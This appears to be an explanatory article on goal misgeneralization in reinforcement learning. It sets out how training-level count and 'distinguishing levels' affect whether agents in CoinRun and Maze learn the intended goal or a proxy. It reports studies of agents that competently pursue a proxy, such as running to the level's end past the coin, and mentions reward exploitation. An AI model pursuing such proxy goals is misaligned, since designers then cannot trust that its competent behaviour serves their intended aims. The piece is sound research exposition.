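# Number of Training Levels and the Separation of Proxy from Goal: Two Kinds of Training Diversity

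## How game-playing agents are trained and how they can learn the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using small video games. In the best known, an agent rewarded in training for reaching a coin kept running to the coin's old location after the researchers moved it.

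An obvious way to try to keep an agent from learning the wrong goal is to vary its training levels more. A set of levels can be varied in two ways. It can contain many different levels, and it can contain levels in which the intended goal and a similar-looking proxy require different behaviour. A program can generate endless new game levels, but even a large and varied set may include none in which the goal and the proxy require different behaviour.

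### Reward, policy and PPO

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward at every step. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. In the games discussed here, the observation is a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and the action is one of 15 button combinations.

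An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single attempt at a single level. Training aims to raise the agent's expected return, the total reward over an episode. Most methods count later rewards for slightly less:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in the episode, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the value used in the CoinRun and maze experiments, a reward that arrives after 50 steps counts for about 95% of its full value, and one that arrives after 500 steps for about 61%. The agent therefore has a mild incentive to reach rewards quickly. It receives only pixels and a numerical reward, with no description of the task. When researchers ascribe a "goal" to the agent, they are summarizing its behaviour and need not assume that the network represents that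 goal.

The training algorithm in these experiments is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between having the agent play for a while with its current policy and making several passes over the recorded play to improve that policy.

The agent has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of a situation, meaning the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its current policy. This estimate is useful because rewards are rare. A well-timed jump over a saw blade earns no immediate reward, and the coin may be two hundred steps away. PPO estimates an action's advantage as the difference between what followed the action and what the critic had predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely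 and those with a negative advantage less likely.

PPO also restrains the size of each change, since a large update can ruin a policy that was working. Write $\rho$ for the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and $\hat{A}$ for its estimated advantage. The algorithm maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

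where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2. Suppose the agent took an action with probability 0.50 and the action turned out well. The update gains by raising that probability as far as 0.60, and gains nothing more beyond it.

In the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, the actor and the critic share an image-processing network. Both learn from the same levels, so the critic can also learn to assign value to the wrong feature of a level.

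### Levels, seeds and generators

An agent that meets near-identical situations each time it plays can score well by memorizing which buttons to press. Many older benchmarks, including Atari games, allow this. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure the problem. CoinRun's levels are procedurally generated, which means that a program, the level generator, builds each one by following rules that leave many details to chance. An integer called the seed determines those details, so the same seed always produces the same level and a different seed almost always produces a different one. CoinRun had $2^{32}$ seeds, a little over four billion.

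In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to a suite of 16 games, the Procgen Benchmark. Across the suite, the generators vary the layout of levels, the artwork and backgrounds, where and when objects appear, and other game-specific details. The designers gave the generators "maximal freedom, subject to basic design constraints".

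Anyone who trains an agent on Procgen chooses how many levels it may see. The software's download page, PyPI's *Procgen Benchmark*, documents two settings, the lowest seed and the number of unique levels, which together determine the set of possible levels. The second setting is the level count, $N$. Setting it to 500 gives a training set of 500 levels, and setting it to zero removes the limit. Changing $N$ does not change the generator's rules, so a feature that the rules hold constant is the same in every level, however many levels there are.

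Researchers test a trained agent on new levels in two different ways, and both go by the name of generalization.

One way to test an agent is to draw unseen levels from the same generator. Cobbe and colleagues did this with CoinRun. Training and test levels came from the same distribution, so the gap between an agent's training and test scores measured how far it had overfitted, that is, learned particulars of its training levels that were no use on other levels. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) introduced a larger suite of games and recommended them for the same purpose, since each can supply separate sets of levels for training and testing.

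The other way is to change the generator and draw test levels from the altered version, which machine-learning researchers call an out-of-distribution test. Langosco and colleagues ran theirs "zero-shot", meaning that the agent did not train on the altered levels beforehand. The same agent can score very differently on the two kinds of test. Whatever the original generator held constant in training, it also holds constant in the unseen levels it produces, so an agent that depends on such a constant will still score well on those levels.

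### The rules of CoinRun and Maze

CoinRun is a simple platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The saws, pacing enemies, and chasms in between are all fatal. The agent is rewarded only for taking the coin, not for covering distance or staying alive. The reward is a fixed amount, 10 points in the Procgen version. In the original version, an episode ends when the agent takes the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 steps.

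The CoinRun generator varies the number and types of platform sections, the position of crates, and the position and type of obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level. This was harmless for measuring overfitting, but it means that "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every level the generator can produce. Getting the coin is the intended goal, the one the reward is given for, while going to the right-hand end is a proxy goal that happens to earn as much in training. Langosco and colleagues point out that another proxy, "go to a tall, left-facing wall", would also fit, because the coin in their training levels always stood beside such a wall.

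In the tests, a modified generator puts the coin at a random place the agent can reach. The rest of the game is unchanged, so an agent that has learned to jump and dodge needs no new skill to get the coin.

In Maze, another Procgen game, the player is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right through a maze to find the single piece of cheese, the only source of reward. There are no enemies or pits. The generator builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method for joining cells into a connected maze without loops, and picks a random size between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25. In the ordinary game, it also puts the cheese at a random spot.

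Here Langosco and colleagues had to make the opposite change. Following a suggestion by Evan Hubinger, they fixed the cheese in the upper right corner for training and returned it to random places for testing. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the obvious proxy is to reach the corner.

In the games as released, Maze's generator scatters the cheese, so it is away from the corner in almost every level, whereas CoinRun always places the coin at the right-hand end. The number of levels does not reveal this difference. Both games belong to a benchmark designed for diversity, and both can generate as many levels as a researcher requests.

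### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

Suppose an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun plays an altered level in which the coin sits on a platform halfway along. The agent may misjudge a jump and die in a pit before reaching the coin, which is a capability failure because its skills did not carry over to the new level. It may instead avoid every pit and enemy but run past the coin and finish at the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the proxy.

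Capability failures and goal misgeneralization both earn zero reward, so distinguishing them requires looking at what the agent did. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and they measured this on levels of the same kind as those used in training. They counted goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin but reached the end of an altered level.

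They also offer a formal definition. It compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through a level. On one explanation the path comes from something that is pursuing a goal, and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goals. On the other it comes from a mere "device", a fixed rule for reacting that no one has optimized for anything, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ averages over many such rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, on the altered levels, its reward is low and

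$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$$

holds on average over its paths. To check that the definition sorts cases as intended, the researchers constructed paths by rule on a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led straight to where the goal used to be came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. Paths that imitated a capability failure, wandering at random unless they struck a memorized route, scored about 0.07.

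The definition is of limited practical use. Langosco and colleagues concede that it is hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for goals, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the definition also does not formally specify what counts as low reward. This matters little in CoinRun, where an agent either gets the coin or does not, but it would matter more in a game with many possible levels of reward.

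Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally define "capable" to mean that the system would achieve the goal after a little further tuning. If an agent could not fetch the moved coin even after such tuning, its failure would count as a capability failure, even if it ran purposefully to the wall. Their definition also applies to any learning system, whereas the one based on $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ applies only to reinforcement learning.

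An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order and that learned in training to follow an expert partner. When its view is flipped upside down, the agent gets stuck and does nothing coherent. When its partner visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows and is penalised repeatedly, scoring well below an agent that stands still.

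In both the sphere and coin examples, the reward is written correctly. Reward misspecification is a separate problem, in which the designers reward something other than what they want and the agent scores well by doing it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to illustrate the difference. The game rewards the agent if and only if it collects the coin, which is exactly what the designers intended, but the agent still learns to go to the end of the level. Rewriting the reward would not help, because the agent already scores poorly on the existing reward when it plays the altered levels.

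### Which kind of variety

Varying the training levels may help prevent goal misgeneralization, but some variety is also necessary for it to occur. Langosco and colleagues list two prerequisites. There must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not later. The training environment must also be diverse enough to teach robust skills, because an agent trained on too few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves and then simply fails when the level changes.

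Procgen supplies that variety by design, but Langosco and colleagues found that it was not enough to prevent goal misgeneralization and wrote that "diversity of a different sort is needed". They meant training levels that sometimes place the coin away from the right-hand end, so that an agent that ignores it loses reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level that separates the two goals in this way a distinguishing level.

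The software lets a researcher set the number of training levels, $N$, separately from the coin's position. A researcher can raise $N$ from 500 to 100,000 and leave every coin at the right-hand end, or hold $N$ at 500 and vary the coin's position in a few of the levels. The question is how each change affects the goal an agent learns, and whether adding enough levels can ever have the same effect as varying the coin's position.

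## What increasing the number of training levels changes

### What the level count measures

A level count, $N$, of 500 means that the training set consists of 500 draws from the levels the generator can produce. $N$ measures how thoroughly the training set samples the generator's range of variation, not how different the levels are from one another. It is also distinct from the number of episodes, because an agent may play the same level thousands of times.

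Suppose a certain arrangement, such as a saw directly after a wide chasm, occurs in a fraction $p$ of the levels the generator makes. The probability that a training set contains no example of it is

$$(1-p)^N$$

If an arrangement occurs in one level in 100, the probability that no training level contains it is 37% for a set of 100 levels and 0.7% for a set of 500. If it occurs in one level in 1,000, the probability is 90% with 100 levels, 37% with 1,000, and about 0.005% with 10,000. A larger $N$ therefore makes the training set more likely to include the generator's rarer arrangements. But ordinary CoinRun never places the coin in the middle of the level, so $p$ is zero for that arrangement and the probability is 1 for every $N$.

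### How an agent memorizes a small set of levels

Procgen games are deterministic, as Cobbe and colleagues note in the Procgen paper, so the same button presses in the same level always lead to the same result. An agent that finds a successful sequence can repeat it whenever that level appears again.

A CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels would play each one roughly 20,000 times, since a training run in the 2018 experiments lasted about two million episodes. Many of the images it sees contain details found in only one level, perhaps a certain background behind a certain crate. When a jump at that spot turns out well, PPO makes the jump more likely given that image. The network can link the jump to the background as easily as to the chasm in front of the character, because the two always appear together in this level. Every later visit reinforces this association. On an unseen level, the same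 background may appear behind flat ground or a saw, and the agent jumps at the wrong moment.

With 16,000 levels, each one appears only about 125 times, and the same background appears with many different obstacles. A jump tied to the background succeeds in some levels and kills the character in others, so on average PPO stops reinforcing it. A jump tied to the edge of the chasm still works in every level. With unlimited levels, a level almost never repeats, so a memorized sequence doesn't help.

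Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the same mistake with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent could learn that three objects on the line mean it is in level 1, and that in level 1 it should reject the triangle. This works perfectly in training and has nothing to do with whether the triangle is defective. They also prove an upper limit on the harm such recognition can do:

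$$\text{return on training levels}-\text{return on all levels}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{N}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

Here $D$ is a constant at least twice any expected return, and $Z_A$ is the actor's representation, the numbers its network computes from a picture. $I(Z_A;L)$ is the mutual information between that representation and the identity of the level, which measures how well one could guess the level from the representation alone. The limit shrinks if there are more levels or if the representation contains less information about the level.

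Mutual information with one of $N$ levels cannot exceed $\ln N$, so the gap is at most $D\sqrt{2\ln N/N}$, even for an agent that recognizes every training level perfectly. This limit is $0.30D$ at 100 levels and $0.04D$ at 10,000, and actual gaps can be much smaller. The theorem applies only when the training levels and "all levels" come from the same distribution.

The network's design affects the other term. When Garcin and colleagues gave the actor and the critic separate networks in Procgen, the actor's representation carried 20% less information about the level's identity than a shared representation did, and the critic's carried 35% more.

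### CoinRun and Procgen, 2018 to 2020

For the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents that differed only in their number of training levels. Eight trained on between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth trained on levels drawn from all the seeds and encountered about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They then scored each agent, without further training, over 10,000 episodes on its training levels and 10,000 on unseen ones.

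With the better of two network designs, an agent trained on 100 levels completed 99.4% of those levels and 66.6% of unseen ones. The difference between these scores, called the generalization gap, was 33 percentage points. Completion of unseen levels rose to 84.8% with 1,000 training levels, 95.9% with 4,000 and 97.8% with 16,000. Completion of training levels stayed near 98%, so the gap shrank to less than one percentage point.

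The number of levels needed depends on the network and the game. A simpler network did equally well from 100 levels, completing 66.8% of unseen ones, but reached only 87.6% from 16,000. In a maze game where the agent sees just the cells around it, 16,000 levels still left a gap of 12 points, and the gap closed only at around 128,000. With $N$ fixed at 500 in CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues also narrowed the gap by penalizing large network weights, by masking random patches of the picture, and by adding randomness to the agent's actions.

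The Procgen paper extended the measurement to all 16 games, training agents for 200 million steps on each set of 100 to 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents strongly overfit small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

Scores on the training levels also rose in many games once $N$ passed a certain size. This differs from supervised learning, where a model usually fits a larger training set less well. For example, in a CoinRun variant with several coins per level, the average training score fell from 14.0 points at 100 levels to 10.4 at 1,600, then rose to 15.2 at about 410,000, by which point the score on unseen levels had caught up with it.

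Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large set contains both easy and hard levels, and the skills the agent learns on the easy ones help it get far enough in the hard ones to earn some reward. They tested the opposite extreme by training agents on one hand-picked hard level in each of eight games, including CoinRun and Maze. Random play almost never reaches the reward in such a level, and after 200 million steps the agents' average return was still zero in all eight games.

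The order in which an agent meets the levels also matters. In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in a fixed sequence, as in many Atari games. Each episode began at the first level, the agent advanced when it completed a level, and any failure ended the episode. The sequence was endless in principle, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game, and only the levels an agent reaches count towards $N$. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training scores looked like progress. But when the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

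### Level-count experiments since 2025

Newer work supports the main result, with some complications. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents to play *Super Mario Bros.* on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. They rewarded three styles of play, all of which earned points for progress and for finishing. The "killer" earned extra points for defeating enemies, and the "collector" for coins and power-ups.

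The plain "runner" won 9% of unseen levels after training on 100 levels and 65% after training on 50,000. The collector's win rate rose from 20% to 86%. Across the whole range, each tenfold increase in $N$ multiplied the odds of winning by between 2.8 and 4.3, depending on the style. A level counted as won if any of ten attempts succeeded, so the chance of winning on a single attempt is lower than these figures.

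The killer's results were less regular, as it won 82% of unseen levels after training on 10,000 levels but only 68% after training on 50,000. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so a larger set meant fewer visits to each level. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies may take more practice per level than running or collecting. They also acknowledge that they varied the number of levels without measuring how diverse the levels were.

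Training for longer does not replace training on more levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games. In Heist, where the player must collect keys to reach a gem, extending training from 8 million to 25 million steps raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, about twice the score of random play. The score on unseen levels, which was statistically indistinguishable from random play after 8 million steps, did not change.

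Keshari mainly argues that a generalization gap means little without that random baseline. In CoinRun on the easy setting, pressing buttons at random earned 3.28 points out of 10 on unseen levels, so an agent that completes 60% of them has learned less than it seems. Scores also depend on how the researcher picks the agent's actions. When Keshari drew actions from the policy's probabilities, as PPO does in training, the agents scored 5.72 on unseen CoinRun levels. When he always took the most probable action, the same agents scored 3.57, which is within the margin of error of chance. Small differences between gaps in different papers are therefore weak evidence, but a fall from 33 points to less than one is far too large to explain this way.

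All these agents began training with random network weights, and a CoinRun agent with only ten training levels would almost certainly memorize them. A system that already has general skills may need far fewer levels than these agents did. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter language model on 22 grid puzzles with hidden rules, using the same five or ten levels of each puzzle throughout. For four of the puzzles, they kept a second set of levels out of training. In one, the average number of levels completed rose from 1.2 to 6.4 on the trained set and from 0.8 to 5.9 on the reserved set. Changes in the other three were smaller and less steady, but the gap between trained and unseen levels did not grow with training. Ning and colleagues concluded that they could leave the levels fixed and put their effort into varying the rules.

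### Which features vary

In 2020 a team of interpretability researchers studied how the number of training levels affects a CoinRun agent's internal features, which are patterns of activity in the network that respond to something in the picture. The team first trained an agent on unlimited levels and found features that picked out coins, saws and enemies. To check that the network relied on these features, they edited its weights to suppress the one for saws. The share of levels in which the agent died on a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while deaths from other causes hardly changed.

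In an agent trained on only 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly over the course of a level, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps remained. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

The team then trained two agents at each of seven level counts. For each agent, two researchers independently judged whether each of eight features responded consistently to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the critic's estimate made sense. The table shows the results of the first run at four of the level counts.

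| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable by researcher 1 | Features judged interpretable by researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8% | 52.5% | 8.75% |
| 1,000 | 74.9% | 11.25% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 90% | 56.25% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 91.25% | 70% |

Completion of unseen levels was nearly the same in the second run, at 64%, 73%, 97% and 99%. The judgements of the features are much less reliable. For the same agent with 100 training levels, one researcher's score was six times the other's. The researchers called the process subjective and noisy, and described the scores as mainly illustrative. They also reported that the judges did not know each agent's level count but could partly infer it from how smoothly the critic's estimate rose. The judges stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which biases the result towards the trend they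 saw. Even so, the average of the four judgements rises from 20% at 100 levels to 84% at 100,000, and a change that size is unlikely to be noise alone.

This work led to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training environment is diverse enough at that level. "Level" here means a scale of description, ranging from patches of colour through whole objects to the rules of the game. CoinRun's generator mainly rearranges objects, and the team found most of the interpretable features in the single network layer that located objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the features at that scale seemed to be mostly memorized combinations of colours. Its rules are few and fixed, and the features in the later layers were mixtures the team found hard to decipher.

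The reasoning behind "only if" is the same as for memorization. Where nothing varies, a network gains nothing by learning a general feature instead of a special-purpose one. The team was less confident in the "if" half, since a feature must also be useful for the task, and considered the whole hypothesis highly unproven. For example, when they retrained the agent with procedurally generated artwork to add variety at the scale of visual patterns, their feature visualization method still produced only featureless clouds of colour. They suspected that an agent could still get through the game by spotting small clusters of pixels, however varied the artwork.

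A later agent, which learned Heist, also complicates the diversity hypothesis. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a small network that failed to learn the game from a few hundred levels but mastered it with unlimited ones. In the later layers, the same units responded to the three keys and the gem, differing only in how strongly they responded, whereas the hypothesis might lead one to expect separate features for each object. Shared units may still be interpretable, and the thesis offers an account of how they work, but they are less tidy than the object features in CoinRun.

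Heist always requires the keys in the order blue, green, red, so training on unlimited levels also gave the agent no reason to stop taking the blue key first. In a test maze with no locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, it still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

If the hypothesis is even roughly right, the number of levels means little unless we also know what changes from level to level. The same $N$ levels can include many layouts, a few styles of artwork and only one coin position. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2024) varied two such features separately in a 3×3 sliding puzzle with eight picture tiles and a gap. Every episode started from a random arrangement, of which there are about 181,000, but the pictures came from a fixed pool of between one and 100 images. Agents learned to restore their training pictures from practically any arrangement,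 but they failed on new pictures even when the pool was larger, and their performance often got worse as it grew. They had therefore generalized across arrangements, which varied widely in training, but not across pictures, which varied little. One hundred pictures is a small pool by Procgen standards, however, and tens of thousands might have worked.

Every experiment that counted completed levels kept the same rule for placing the goal in testing as in training. Completing 99% of unseen CoinRun levels therefore shows that an agent can cope with new layouts, but not whether it was heading for the coin or for the end of the level.

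The interpretability team ran into this ambiguity when trying to identify which objects raised the critic's estimate. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2% when the end of a level, with its coin and long wall, comes into view. The network could add 1% each for the coin and the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both would have much the same effect on every level the generator makes.

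## What it means to separate a proxy from the intended goal

Heading for the coin rather than the end of the level changes an agent's training score only in levels where the two require different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this observation into a definition that applies to individual levels.

### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

The symbol $\theta$ denotes a level, and $R$ denotes the reward function of the intended goal, such as one point for reaching the cheese. The reward function $\tilde{R}$ expresses the proxy, such as one point for reaching the corner. It is used only to identify the policies that pursue the proxy perfectly, and no agent is trained on it. $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under $R$.

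A level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

The condition holds when every policy that is best for the proxy (the left-hand set) is also best for the intended goal (the right-hand set). An agent can then follow the proxy perfectly and still earn the highest possible return, so training on the level never discourages pursuing the proxy.

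A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy $\pi$ that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than $C$:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\;<\;\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C$$

The constant $C \ge 0$ sets how much return an agent must lose by pursuing the proxy for a level to count as distinguishing. With $C=0$, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger $C$, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy loses some return there, but not enough. $C$ supplies the threshold for low reward that Langosco and colleagues' definition lacked.

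The full name of the second category is "possibly proxy $C$-distinguishing". It includes "possibly" because several policies may be equally good for the proxy, and only some of them may neglect the intended goal. An agent that pursues the proxy might have learned a policy that doesn't neglect it.

The definition treats the proxy and the intended goal differently. A level can be non-distinguishing even if some policies that are best for the intended goal score badly on the proxy. Those policies are not a concern, since they do what the designers want. The concern is an agent that pursues the proxy at the expense of the goal, and whether training discourages this depends only on the reward that proxy-following policies receive.

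Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe the change from training to deployment by the share of levels that are $C$-distinguishing. This share is $\alpha$ in training, where the rest of the levels are non-distinguishing, and $\beta$ in deployment, with $0\le\alpha<\beta\le 1$. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is near zero and $\beta$ is near one, because following the proxy then almost never hurts the agent's return in training but almost always does in deployment. They prove that if $\alpha$ is small enough, a policy can come close to the best possible training return while pursuing the proxy in every level. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so $\alpha$ is zero.

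Distinguishing levels help only if the designers can train the agent on them and the reward is correct there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both conditions as assumptions. If a designer moved the cheese but the program still rewarded the agent for reaching the corner, the new levels would reinforce the proxy.

### A worked example in a small maze

Suppose a corridor leads from the mouse to the top-left corner, eight steps away. A dead-end branch two cells long leaves the corridor after three steps. The mouse earns one point for reaching the cheese. The proxy is "go to the corner", which earns one imaginary point on the first visit. Play continues after the mouse reaches either the cheese or the corner. A point earned on step $d$ contributes $\gamma^{d-1}$ to the return. The table uses $\gamma=0.9$, lower than in the real experiments, to make the differences easy to see.

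| Position of the cheese | Steps to the cheese | Best possible return | Return of a policy that goes to the corner and stays there | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 8 | 0.478 | 0.478 | Non-distinguishing |
| In the corridor, on the way to the corner | 4 | 0.729 | 0.729 | Non-distinguishing |
| At the end of the side branch | 5 | 0.656 | 0 | Distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.656 |

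When the cheese is in the corridor, the mouse must run over it to reach the corner. Every optimal policy for the corner therefore also collects the cheese on step 4, the earliest possible step. But a policy can be optimal for the cheese without ever reaching the corner, because the mouse can stop once it has the cheese. A symmetrical definition would count this level as separating the two goals, even though the level gives a corner-seeking agent no reason to change.

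When the cheese is in the side branch, more than one policy is optimal for the proxy. One goes to the corner and stays there, which gives a return of 0 whatever the discount factor. Another goes to the corner and then comes back for the cheese, reaching it on step 15 for a return of 0.229. At the discount factor of 0.999 used in the real experiments, this second policy would get 0.986, only 0.01 below the best possible return of 0.996, so training would discourage it very weakly.

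The middle row depends on whether the episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, as it does in the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built. Under that rule, cheese in a narrow corridor would make the corner unreachable, so every policy would earn zero proxy reward. All policies would therefore tie as best for the proxy, including one that stands still and never gets the cheese, and the level would count as distinguishing. Yet an agent that had learned to head for the corner would walk into the cheese and collect full reward. In a more open maze with several shortest routes to the corner, the level would be distinguishing under either rule, because some of those routes would miss the cheese.

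If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns zero and the level is non-distinguishing, even if the cheese has been moved. This happened in about 7% of the levels from the generator that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to scatter the cheese. When they set $\alpha$ to 10%, the agent could therefore learn something about the cheese from only about 9% of the levels.

CoinRun has a similar complication, since an agent that ignores the coin may still touch it while running to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible and counting accidental hits. The share of levels with a randomly placed coin is therefore an upper estimate of the share in which running right makes the agent miss the reward.

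### Correlation and rewarded behaviour

Breaking the correlation between the cheese and the corner is not enough to separate the goals. Suppose a generator puts the cheese in a random cell of the corridor in every level, and play continues after the agent collects it. The cheese is then in the corner in only one level in eight, but an agent that goes to the corner still collects the cheese every time, so $\alpha$ is zero.

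*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) does define a proxy by correlation, but for a different purpose, which is to study how systems exploit a misspecified reward. A proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Average vehicle speed is a proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated under normal driving. The correlation can break down once a system is trained to maximize speed.

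This measure gives a different result for the corridor. Suppose the base policy walks its eight steps, with the cheese on step 4 and the corner on step 8. The two rewards never arrive on the same step, so their correlation is slightly negative, about −0.14 if all eight steps count equally. The corner would not qualify as a proxy under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, although one policy is best for both rewards. Correlation helps show whether a reward tracks the designers' wishes under familiar behaviour, but whether training discourages a proxy depends on what the proxy's best policies earn in each level.

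### How often the goal moves and how far

Researchers decorrelate a proxy from the goal by making some training levels in which pursuing the proxy does not achieve the goal. They can do this by changing either how often the goal moves or how far it moves.

Langosco and colleagues varied the frequency in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in a chosen share of the training levels and leaving it at the right-hand end in the others. In the maze they varied the range, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarging the region from size 1 to size 16. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied both in a further experiment. With probability $\alpha$, their generator placed the cheese somewhere in a $c$ by $c$ square of cells around the corner. Setting $c$ to 1 kept the cheese in the corner, and setting $c$ to 13 allowed it anywhere in the maze.

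A small range can produce a high frequency. If the generator always uses a 2-by-2 square and every cell is equally likely, the cheese is away from the corner in 75% of levels, and with a 5-by-5 square in 96%. So $\alpha$ is very high for the proxy "go to the corner and stay there". But the agent could instead learn the proxy "go to the corner and search the cells around it". It would then find the cheese in every training level and lose only a few steps, each of which reduces the discounted reward by 0.1% at a discount factor of 0.999. It would miss cheese at the other end of the maze. Raising the frequency without widening the range does not separate this proxy from the goal, because the agent still finds the cheese in every added level. This may be why Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

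The opposite arrangement rarely moves the cheese, but when it does, the cheese can go anywhere. Each level with the cheese far from the corner counts against both corner proxies, but these levels are so rare that the agent can fail all of them with little loss in average return.

### Setting the level count and the distinguishing share independently

A training set of $N$ levels contains about $\alpha N$ distinguishing levels on average. The table compares 500 levels with 100,000, and $\alpha = 0$ with $\alpha = 2\%$.

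| | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=2\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| **500 levels** | No distinguishing levels. The agent may memorize the levels, and nothing in them counts against the proxy. | About 10 distinguishing levels. They count against the proxy, but the agent may memorize what to do in each. |
| **100,000 levels** | No distinguishing levels. The agent can learn skills that carry over to new layouts, and nothing counts against the proxy. | About 2,000 distinguishing levels. The agent can learn general skills and loses reward in many different layouts if it follows the proxy. |

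Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, so ordinary CoinRun belongs in the lower left cell. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of those levels moves the experiment to the lower right cell without adding any levels.

$N$ and $\alpha$ interact only through chance. When $\alpha$ is low but above zero, a small training set may contain no distinguishing level, and a larger $N$ makes that less likely.

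Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied $\alpha$ while keeping the number of levels effectively unlimited. They drew a new batch of 256 mazes for every round of training, or about 1.6 million mazes over a run of 200 million steps. At the lowest positive $\alpha$, 0.001%, about 16 of those mazes had scattered cheese, compared with about 156,000 at 10%.

The choice of environments also matters in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Observing the agent in one fixed environment cannot identify its reward function, because other reward functions explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an observer who can choose how the environment responds to actions can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, using a number of experiments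 that grows only logarithmically. The observer needs few environments because each one is chosen to tell the remaining candidates apart. In training, the designer knows the reward and the agent has to learn it, but a redundant environment is just as uninformative.

### Several proxies at once

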